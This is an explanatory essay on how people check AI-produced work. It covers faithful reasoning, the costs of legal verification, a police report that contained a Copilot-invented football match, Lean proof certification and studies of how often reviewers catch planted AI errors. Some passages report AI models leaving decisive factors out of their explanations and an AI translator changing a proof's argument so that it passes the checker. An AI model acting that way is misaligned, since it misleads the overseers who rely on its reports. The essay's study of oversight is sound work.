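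According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, two groups of researchers found in 2025 that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. That makes the reasoning better evidence on hard problems than on easy ones. Even then, *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that a model can appear faithful while leaving key factors out of its explanation.

A reviewer who can run the system again can test its explanation. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factors that a model's explanation lists as decisive and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. If the water company's report lists the failure rate as decisive, Maria can double the failures in a copy of the logs and ask for a new report. If the recommendation and its wording barely change, the failure rate probably wasn't decisive. A changed recommendation would show that the failure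 rate affects the system's output, but not that the system counted the failures correctly.

The explanation is still useful as an argument. If it refers to "12 failures in the past year", Maria can look them up, whether or not the model used that sentence to reach its conclusion. Similarly, a valid proof is valid even if its author guessed the theorem first. But Maria can't assume that the explanation mentions everything that affected the answer.

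### Does checking the work mean doing it again?

All six checks take time, and the purpose of using AI was to save time. Relins and Birks, who study policing at the University of Leeds, argue that for much of the analysis people now hand to AI, the two aims can't be combined. An officer who receives only a risk score can weigh it against what else the officer knows, as a judge can, but an AI system that writes the whole assessment does the officer's own analytical work. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

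1. To find an error in an AI system's analysis, a reviewer must already have the correct analysis or work it out independently.
2. A reviewer who already has it doesn't need the system's version.
3. A reviewer who works it out repeats the work that the system was supposed to save.
4. So an organisation can have the full saving or a review that finds errors, but not both.

A reviewer can often validate reasoning they did not produce, because checking an answer often takes less work than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are correct. Multiplying 81 by 99 gives 8,019, which shows that this pair is wrong without revealing the right answer.

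Reports contain many errors like this, which a reviewer can find one at a time. Maria could spot the eight months without having decided whether the company should replace the station. Suppose an engineer would have taken 40 hours to write the report, and it makes 200 factual claims that each take three minutes to look up. Checking them all takes 10 hours, which is a quarter of the time saved, and fixing any errors takes more time.

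It is also doubtful that a second analysis is redundant. A reviewer who has already reached a conclusion can still learn from a system that disagrees, just as doctors ask for second opinions.

But it is easier to find one error than to establish that there are none. Maria can send the report back over a single wrong date, but to approve it she needs some confidence about everything she didn't look at. Relins and Birks have a stronger case here, because a document can mislead even when each of its sentences is true. They point out that a report can leave out or overemphasise relevant evidence. They also give an example of framing, where a model describes one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed". Either word might be defensible in its own report, so this is one of the faults that a reviewer can see only across many outputs.

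Williams makes a similar point about legal drafting. A reviewer can catch a fabricated citation by checking a legal database, but nothing in a draft points to a controlling case it omits. Williams concludes that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work.

A reviewer can find common omissions without already having the correct analysis, by sampling the source material. Suppose an AI system summarises 400 witness statements and ignores a complaint that appears in 40 of them. A reviewer who reads 20 statements at random, or 5% of the total, has about an 88% chance of seeing the complaint at least once. If the complaint appears in just one statement, the chance falls to 5%, and the reviewer has to read nearly everything to be confident of finding it. A lawyer who happens to know the missing case would notice its absence at once, but only because they already had that piece of the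 correct analysis, much as Relins and Birks say.

So their dilemma holds for rare, decisive omissions and for judgements about how much weight a large body of evidence deserves, but not for faults that a reviewer can find one at a time. An organisation that wants to save time could therefore look up the individual claims and put the remaining effort into an independent search for omissions.

### The verification-value paradox

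Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that as AI makes legal work more efficient, lawyers have a correspondingly greater need to verify its outputs by hand, so the net value to them (the efficiency gain minus the cost of verification) is often negligible. Yuvaraj argues for checking everything because AI models don't comprehend whether facts are accurate, and their users often can't see how they reached an answer. Lawyers also have strict duties of honesty to the court.

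In Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, Stephen Embry describes a lawyer who uses AI for research that would normally take 10 hours and gets back 25 case citations. Someone has to confirm that each case exists and supports the point, which Embry thinks could take eight hours or more. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per citation and would save two hours, less the time spent using the tool. At 24 minutes per citation the saving is gone, and at 10 minutes it is nearly six hours. Whether the lawyer saves time therefore depends almost entirely on how long each citation takes to check, which Embry didn't measure.

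*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj has no time measurements. It also argues that lawyers have always checked junior colleagues' work, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing from a blank page, even with verification, but it gives no measurements for the claim about editing. A practising lawyer replied in the comments that a made-up case is different because it can take a long time to establish that something doesn't exist, and that the burden also includes whatever the AI system has omitted.

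The paradox also has a gap. In a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj explains that the more people trust AI, the more damaging its mistakes become and the more important it is to verify. This explains why checking matters more, but not why it would take longer. Twenty-five citations take the same time to check whether the draft took a minute or a week to write. Total checking time would rise if lawyers used the extra speed to file more, and there is some sign of this. *Who Checks the Citations?* reports that the burden on courts is growing because there are more filings and more citations in each.

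Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis, which seems right. It is most plausible for legal research, where a careful lawyer has to read the cited cases anyway and AI saves only the time spent finding and writing them up. It is less plausible for putting known facts into chronological order, where a reviewer can compare each entry with the file.

### The football match that never happened

In November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. A safety advisory group run by the city council considered whether the Israeli club's fans should attend. In a report for the group's meeting on 24 October, West Midlands Police stated that Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in the UK against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

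Guildford (2026), the force's chief constable at the time, traced the error in a letter to a parliamentary committee. On 5 September 2025, the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in the UK. The results went by email to the silver commander, the officer responsible for the tactical plan, who noted them in it. The intelligence manager then briefed a meeting of senior officers on 17 September. Nobody removed the match in the nearly seven weeks between the search and the report dated 23 October, in which it appeared.

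Official inquiries blamed the lack of checking. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), found that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure and that the force "didn't properly validate" everything it relied on. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence" and criticised the safety advisory group for not challenging the evidence. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

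The most direct way to catch the error was to trace the claim to a source. Any officer could have looked for the match in a published fixture list, without having a view on whether the fans should come. Trying to use the information would also have exposed the error. The force was collecting other police forces' experience of these fans, and an officer who called the Metropolitan Police about the West Ham match would have learned that it never took place.

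The match was only one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed, and the case for the ban didn't rest on it. The group had already advised against admitting away fans on 16 October, after an oral briefing that didn't include the match. The committee found that the "tipping point" was the police's account of disorder in Amsterdam when Maccabi Tel Aviv played there in 2024. It also saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims in that account came from Copilot. The six checks would have dealt differently with the invented match and with the force's one-sided picture of the risk:

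| Check | The invented match | The one-sided picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reperformance | Would catch it if the second search used match records | Could catch it if a separate team assessed all the intelligence |
| Tracing claims to sources | Would catch it in minutes | Would correct exaggerations, but not omissions |
| Testing against the world | Would catch it with one phone call | Could not test the forecast before the match |
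| Own estimate first | Unlikely to help, because the match was plausible | Could help an officer who knew the local threats |
| Checking the decisive steps | Might skip it, because the ban didn't depend on it | Would lead the reviewer to the Amsterdam claims |
| Track record | Would only give a reason to check | Would only give a reason to check |

Tracing would also have corrected much of the Amsterdam account. The report claimed that Maccabi fans had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river". Dutch police told the inspectors that the person who ended up in a canal was a Maccabi supporter, and that the attackers were apparently from a pro-Palestinian group. The official Dutch reports confirmed this, and West Midlands Police had already assessed those reports when planning for the match.

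Correcting every sentence would still have left the report unbalanced. The force had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were threatening to "arm themselves" against the visiting fans, but the evidence it gave the group focused heavily on the danger from the fans. Cooke attributed the imbalance to the officers' confirmation bias and did not blame the AI tool. A reviewer would have needed the intelligence log or the views of the local Jewish community to notice the imbalance. The force did not properly consult that community until after the decision.

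## What is left for people to check when a computer has verified a proof?

Mathematics is the clearest case in which someone can validate work they didn't produce. A proof has to include every step its conclusion depends on, so a missing step is a fault in the proof itself, whereas a police report can mislead by leaving something out that rereading won't reveal. A computer can now do most of the validating in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with code for a computer to check. People still have work to do on such papers, but reading the proofs is no longer the main part of it.

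### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, it is the most popular such system among mathematicians. Checking a proof in Lean takes four steps:

1. A person or an AI system writes the theorem's statement in Lean. Each term in it needs a definition, which usually builds on simpler ones. Most people start from Mathlib, a shared library with over 100,000 definitions.
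2. The person or AI system writes a proof, and may use any method to find it, including guesswork.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows by the rules of logic from earlier steps or from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof.
4. On request, Lean lists the axioms the proof used. Ordinary mathematics needs at most three standard ones. An author can skip a step by writing "sorry", but the gap then appears in the list as an extra axiom.

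If the proof passes, the formal statement follows from the axioms, however the author found the proof.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant, whether the definitions under it are right, whether the axioms are acceptable and whether the kernel works. The axioms are the easiest to check, since a reviewer can list them with one command and look for any beyond the usual three.

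The kernel is harder to judge, because it is a program and can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), describes how Lean's kernel accepted a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture in July 2026. The developers issued a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. The usual protection is to run several separately written checkers, so that a false proof has to get past all of them. But an outdated version of a second checker had accepted the same false proof because of an unrelated bug. Two checkers that rarely make the same mistake by chance may still both accept a false proof constructed to exploit bugs in each.

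Lean now also comes with con-leche, a checker that has a proof of its own reliability. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the AI model Claude wrote the checker and the proof under heavy human supervision. Lean's original kernel checked the proof, which assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. So the regress doesn't quite end, but it reaches an assumption that most mathematicians already make. The supervisor, Joachim Breitner, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

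### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as 20 is the sum of 7 and 13. Suppose someone asks an AI system to prove that for every even number *n* from 6 upwards, there are primes *p* and *q* such that

(*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0.

This is a different claim, though it looks the same. Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so subtraction stops at zero, and 6 − 20 comes out as 0. The system can therefore choose 3 and 3 every time. The proof is valid, but it shows only that 6 is never larger than *n*.

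*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) constructs a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture that relies on this kind of subtraction. All six kernels accepted the proof, but when Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 was the right sum for only one of them. A reviewer who checked only that Lean accepted the proof would have approved it as readily as a real one, so the review would have been nominal. The reviewer could have found the problem in a minute by working through the case *n* = 20.

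Other mistakes in a statement don't cause this harm. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. If someone forgets to exclude zero, the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean will not accept a proof of it.

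Lean therefore guards against mistakes that make a statement false, but not against mistakes that make it easier to prove. If an AI system attempts a thousand statements, some containing mistakes, it will tend to prove the ones that mistakes made easier, so those mistakes will tend to be more common among the proved statements than in the original list.

Some theorem statements take little work to check because they need only a few lines on top of Mathlib's definitions, which experts have already examined. Others need thousands of lines of new definitions. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of certain algebraic structures. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions behind the statement and had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones. He writes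 that by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. The proof counts as evidence because a wrong entry in the list would probably have made the theorem false. A proof would be much weaker evidence for a statement that an error could make too easy to prove.

A reviewer also has to check that the code and the paper make the same claim. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper settled a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covered only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, but readers might assume that "comes with Lean code" meant "Lean checked the main result".

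Even when the written and formal statements of a theorem match, the written argument may not be the one the computer checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, and it may change the argument to get it accepted. The theorem would still be true, but a student who studied the written proof might learn a faulty argument.

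### The Jacobian conjecture

The smallest human check among the results of 2026 concerned the Jacobian conjecture. In three dimensions, the conjecture is about rules that turn three numbers into three others using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a rule stretches space near each point. If it isn't zero at a point, different inputs near that point give different outputs. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the rule has an inverse, so no two inputs, however far apart, can share an output.

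In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with the AI model Claude Fable. Terence Tao gives it in full in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. With *a* standing for 1 + *xy*, the three outputs are:

- *a*³*z* + *y*²*a*(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*xa*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

A reviewer has to confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes some algebra by hand or a moment with software. The reviewer also has to confirm that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, for example, the last line comes to 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the other sums are just as simple. If both checks succeed, the conjecture is false in three dimensions, and the reviewer doesn't need to know how Fable found the rule.

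Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also confirmed the counterexample in Isabelle, a different proof assistant, in an entry dated the day of the announcement. But the computer was a convenience here, because a person could check the counterexample by hand, just as they could check the factors of 8,051.

The check doesn't show why such a rule exists. The determinant could have contained more than a thousand terms that vary with the input, and all of them cancel. Tao puts the number at 1,299, but the formula beside it gives 1,329. The slip is harmless because neither check uses that number.

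Mathematicians soon found a partial explanation, which Tao sets out in the same post. The cubic (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) splits into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which bracket stands alone. So multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one can give the same output for three different inputs. If the two factors share no root, it is still clear after a small change which root belongs to which factor, so nearby inputs give different outputs. The counterexample is a disguised version of this multiplication. One step of the disguise works by what Tao calls a miracle, and he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

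### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Most proofs can't be reduced to a page of arithmetic. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis's conjecture about quantum computers. Its paper, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), describes a dial wired to many switches, which affect its reading only in small groups. If the reading varies at all, the theorem guarantees that at least one switch makes a noticeable difference, however many switches there are. It follows that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

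The company's system, running a non-public Anthropic model, produced a complete proof on the third day, and Lean verified it. Four researchers, including Guy Blanc of MIT and Li-Yang Tan of Stanford, then worked through the argument and wrote an exposition for other experts.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and experts had understood it. He had reason to want both, since in 2019 he had blogged about an attempted proof that later turned out to be wrong. Experts get tired and skip things, so the certificate is better evidence that every step holds. But experts are more likely to notice if the formal statement differs slightly from the conjecture, and only they could explain to colleagues how the argument works.

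Neither could stop people from misreading the result. One computer scientist told 137,000 followers on X that the proof had killed the dream of quantum supremacy, the idea that quantum computers can far outperform ordinary ones. Aaronson replied that the proof ruled out only one kind of speed-up, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist. People who use a verified theorem still have to know what it implies.

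### Surveying a proof and understanding it

Philosophers began arguing about unread proofs long before AI could write them. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and used a computer to work through them. In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), Thomas Tymoczko objected that mathematicians couldn't survey this proof, meaning read it through and check it for themselves. He imagined a community with a genius called Simon, who stops giving proofs and just announces that he has verified a result. The others come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer had the same form, though there was better evidence that the computer was reliable, and that it brought an element of experiment into mathematics.

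The comparison with Simon still has some force. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), a post on the blog Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that believing a result because Lean verified it is "basically an appeal to authority". But anyone with a powerful enough computer can rerun a Lean proof, whereas Simon's followers have only his word. Lean also has an advantage over the program Appel and Haken wrote for a single problem, because Lean's kernel checks every proof by the same rules, so thousands of other proofs help to test it.

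After Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, he learned how hard it can be for people to check a proof. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, and his proof combined long written arguments with extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a journal, gave it to a team of 12 referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was right, but had run out of energy and couldn't check all the calculations. The journal published the proof in 2005, and Hales led a project to verify it formally, which finished in 2014. He estimates that the project took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines. In 2026, an AI system took 11 days to write 13 million lines verifying Fermat's Last Theorem.

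William Thurston, a leading geometer, thought the arguments about certainty missed what mathematicians wanted. In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), he wrote that few people had doubted the four-colour theorem, but many still wanted to understand why it was true. He also described his early work on foliations, a topic in geometry, in which he proved one theorem after another. The theorems were correct, but his papers conveyed little of how he thought, and other mathematicians left the field because they expected him to solve its remaining problems.

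DeMillo and Lipton have argued since 1979 that a theorem comes to count as true only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they call OpenAI's 722 papers "industrial pollution". They are right that human attention is scarce. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson reported that the day after the proofs were released, almost no human seemed to have understood any of them. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years on one of the problems but could not read the paper on it without AI help. She still suspected that a more natural proof existed.

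Mathematicians no longer wait for understanding before they accept a theorem. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 24 years to read it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checking program got through it in under 28 minutes. On 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) declared full confidence in the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge couldn't have adjusted it to suit the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*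 (KIberblick, 2026), a German news article, noted on 22 November that nobody had yet understood the proof.

People still did a great deal of work here, examining the statement and the checkers, but they left the argument to the computer. Mathematicians can now safely use the theorem in other proofs. They don't yet know which ideas make it true, whether those ideas would solve related problems, or how to teach them, so the proof is a poor guide to what to try next.

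### Why few professions have an equivalent

Lean can check a proof because mathematicians can state a claim exactly, agree on the axioms and require every step to follow. A doctor can't derive a diagnosis from agreed axioms, and lawyers often disagree about what a statute means before they apply it. Software comes closer, since programmers can sometimes state precisely what a program should do.

Lean could check some of the water company's report. It would accept the faulty version's calculation that waiting gains the company £16,000 a year, because the arithmetic is correct. The figure of 12 failures would have to be entered as an assumption. Seeing it listed might have prompted Daniel to ask where it came from, but someone would still have had to open the pump logs to find that it covered only eight months.

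## How often do reviewers catch the errors in AI-produced work?

A computer can check the steps of a formal proof, but in most other work a person has to notice the errors. To measure how often people do, researchers plant errors in AI output and count how many the reviewers catch. A company looking back over its approved reports usually can't calculate this catch rate, because it doesn't know which reports are faulty. Doctors took part in many of these experiments, and the average catch rates mostly fall between 20% and 60%.

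### An AI system that breaks down

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 11 experienced doctors, 19 residents and 18 final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Each participant heard four blocks of ten recordings and saw an AI system's verdict on each one. They had read that the system was 96% accurate, but the researchers had set its verdicts so that nine of the ten were right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had gone wrong.

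As the system became less accurate, the participants' accuracy also fell, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI verdict in the last block was wrong, so participants were right only when they rejected it. This means they caught 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% they would have caught by guessing at random.

Few of them realised that the system was failing. Six of the 48 mentioned in a questionnaire afterwards that it had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

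Half of the participants had to give their own verdict before they saw the AI system's. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help, but it didn't. In the last block, the final verdicts of people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw the AI verdict first. Their unaided verdicts were still about as accurate as at the start, so on balance they were giving up correct answers after seeing incorrect ones from the AI. With 24 people in each group, a gap of this size could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't establish that judging first does harm. But the results are hard to reconcile with a large benefit.

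### Chatbots with tempting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026) studied a more everyday situation in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, where people answered questions and could consult a chatbot if they liked. Their three experiments covered 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. The questions were puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Hidden instructions made the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation either way.

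In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so their catch rate was 20.2% and their false-rejection rate was 7.3%. People with no chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71% when the chatbot had the right answer and 32% when it had the wrong one. Overall, people with access were more confident than those without it.

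Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI system's answer without scrutinising it. The name goes a little beyond the evidence. Someone who works on the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrives at 10p and then sees the chatbot agree would count as following its wrong answer, even though they reached it themselves. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed the chatbot's wrong answers might have made the same mistake without it. The fall from 46% to 32% is better evidence that the chatbot caused mistakes, and it is much less dramatic than the 80% figure.

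In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle. When they consulted the chatbot, they followed 67% of its right answers and 72% of its wrong ones. Their catch rate (28%) was no higher than their false-rejection rate (33%), so whether they followed an answer did not indicate whether it was right. Some of these rejections may be timeouts, which Shaw and Nave scored as wrong answers. People without the limit did somewhat better, following 80% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

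### Doctors with faulty drafts and faulty advice

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation closer to professional work than puzzles are, in which 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area answered patients' messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, each doctor received 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor addressed all four. In a survey, 90% of them agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

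Each error got past 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors, but only seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent a given faulty draft without any edits, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. So several doctors must have edited a faulty draft without correcting the error. A hospital that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have counted them as careful reviewers.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did about as badly. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it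 was wrong. The most experienced gave the right rating 82% and 46% of the time, respectively.

The inexperienced readers therefore corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the right ones. They may have caught somewhat more of the errors than this, because a reader could reject a wrong rating and choose another wrong one.

Doctors trained to use AI can also be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for the doctors with unaltered advice. If the two groups did equally well on the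 three cases where both had unaltered advice, the difference on the other three was about twice as large. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the results can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors learn from evidence that an AI system is wrong. They recruited doctors online to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The doctors saw the outcome after each decision, so they could have worked out that the labels made no difference.

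Most of the doctors didn't catch the error. They gave the drug to 89% of the patients in the "highly sensitive" group and 56% of the others. Since the drug worked equally well for everyone, that gap would mean about 17 fewer recoveries per 100 patients in the second group. Afterwards, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both.

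In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still rated it at 68 and 47.

The doctors' decisions also limited what they could learn. A doctor who treats 27 of the 30 patients in the "highly sensitive" group sees only three who went without the drug, which is too few to judge whether it helps. The task was also artificial, with only the label and the outcomes to go on, and nobody had told the doctors that the system might be unproven. Vinas and colleagues suggest that they might have paid more attention to the outcomes if the system had been labelled "experimental". The result is good evidence that a label can shape what doctors do and believe, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers catch errors.

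### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and trust a system too little. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make an error, even when it does better than a human forecaster. They called this "algorithm aversion". In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the reverse, "algorithm appreciation". In Shaw and Nave's summary, people frequently prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's in structured tasks. The two findings are compatible, since someone can start out favouring a system and abandon it after a visible mistake.

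People who rate AI advice poorly can still be misled by it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave doctors chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers presented some of it as AI-generated. Radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert.

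Some experts keep making errors even when an AI system points to the right answer. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans, half of which showed a severe narrowing of the aortic valve. Without AI, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI system flagged every severe case, but their misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly when they used it. Most of the remaining errors were in a type of severe case that is hard to recognise. The system also flagged some moderate cases, so the cardiologists couldn't just accept every flag. Using it did make them faster and more consistent.

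Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 50 doctors and a set of written cases, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors using conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors using conventional resources. Doctors with access to the model therefore gained very little from a tool that outperformed them. It is unclear from the scores alone whether they read good advice and rejected it, or asked questions that didn't bring it out.

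There was a similar loss in the heart-sound trial. In its first block, the AI system was right 90% of the time and the participants 81%, so they would have done better by accepting all of the system's verdicts. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct verdicts, depending on how often they caught the single wrong one.

When a task has only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong answer removes an error and rejecting a right one creates an error. If *p* is the share of AI answers that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-rejection rate, a review improves accuracy only when

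*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *f*.

If the participants caught 58% of the AI system's errors throughout, they would have wrongly rejected about 16% of its correct verdicts in the first block. Their review would then improve on the system only if more than about 22% of its verdicts were wrong. If 10 verdicts in 1,000 were wrong, they would correct about 6 and wrongly overturn about 158 correct ones. In a hospital the damage would usually be smaller, because a doctor who disagreed with the system could order another test before changing the diagnosis.

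"When combinations of humans and AI are useful" (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to do worse than the stronger partner when that was the AI, and better when it was the person. It also did worse on decisions than on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing.

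The heart-sound trial is less encouraging than that average. In the last three blocks, participants did worse with the AI system than without it, even though they were more accurate than the system and one might therefore hope for a gain.

Later reviews of medical AI report that people rely on it both too much and too little. Of the 57 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 10 described over-reliance or related biases. Researchers can observe over-reliance only when the AI system is sometimes wrong, so this count doesn't show that it is rare. In other studies, clinicians dismissed alerts or were slow to adopt the system. Some studies also found that trust collapsed after people saw an error, even though the system was performing as well as anyone should have expected. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a study of 223 healthcare professionals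 in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

An AI system can be useful even if reviewers catch few of its errors. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, against 46% for people without it. If people had kept using it in the same way, access would have done more harm than good only if the chatbot had been wrong more than about 64% of the time. So an organisation can reasonably adopt an AI system that its staff rarely correct, as long as it doesn't count their review as protection against the system's errors.

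### Attempts to raise the catch rate

The clearest improvement was in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each of their answers was right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

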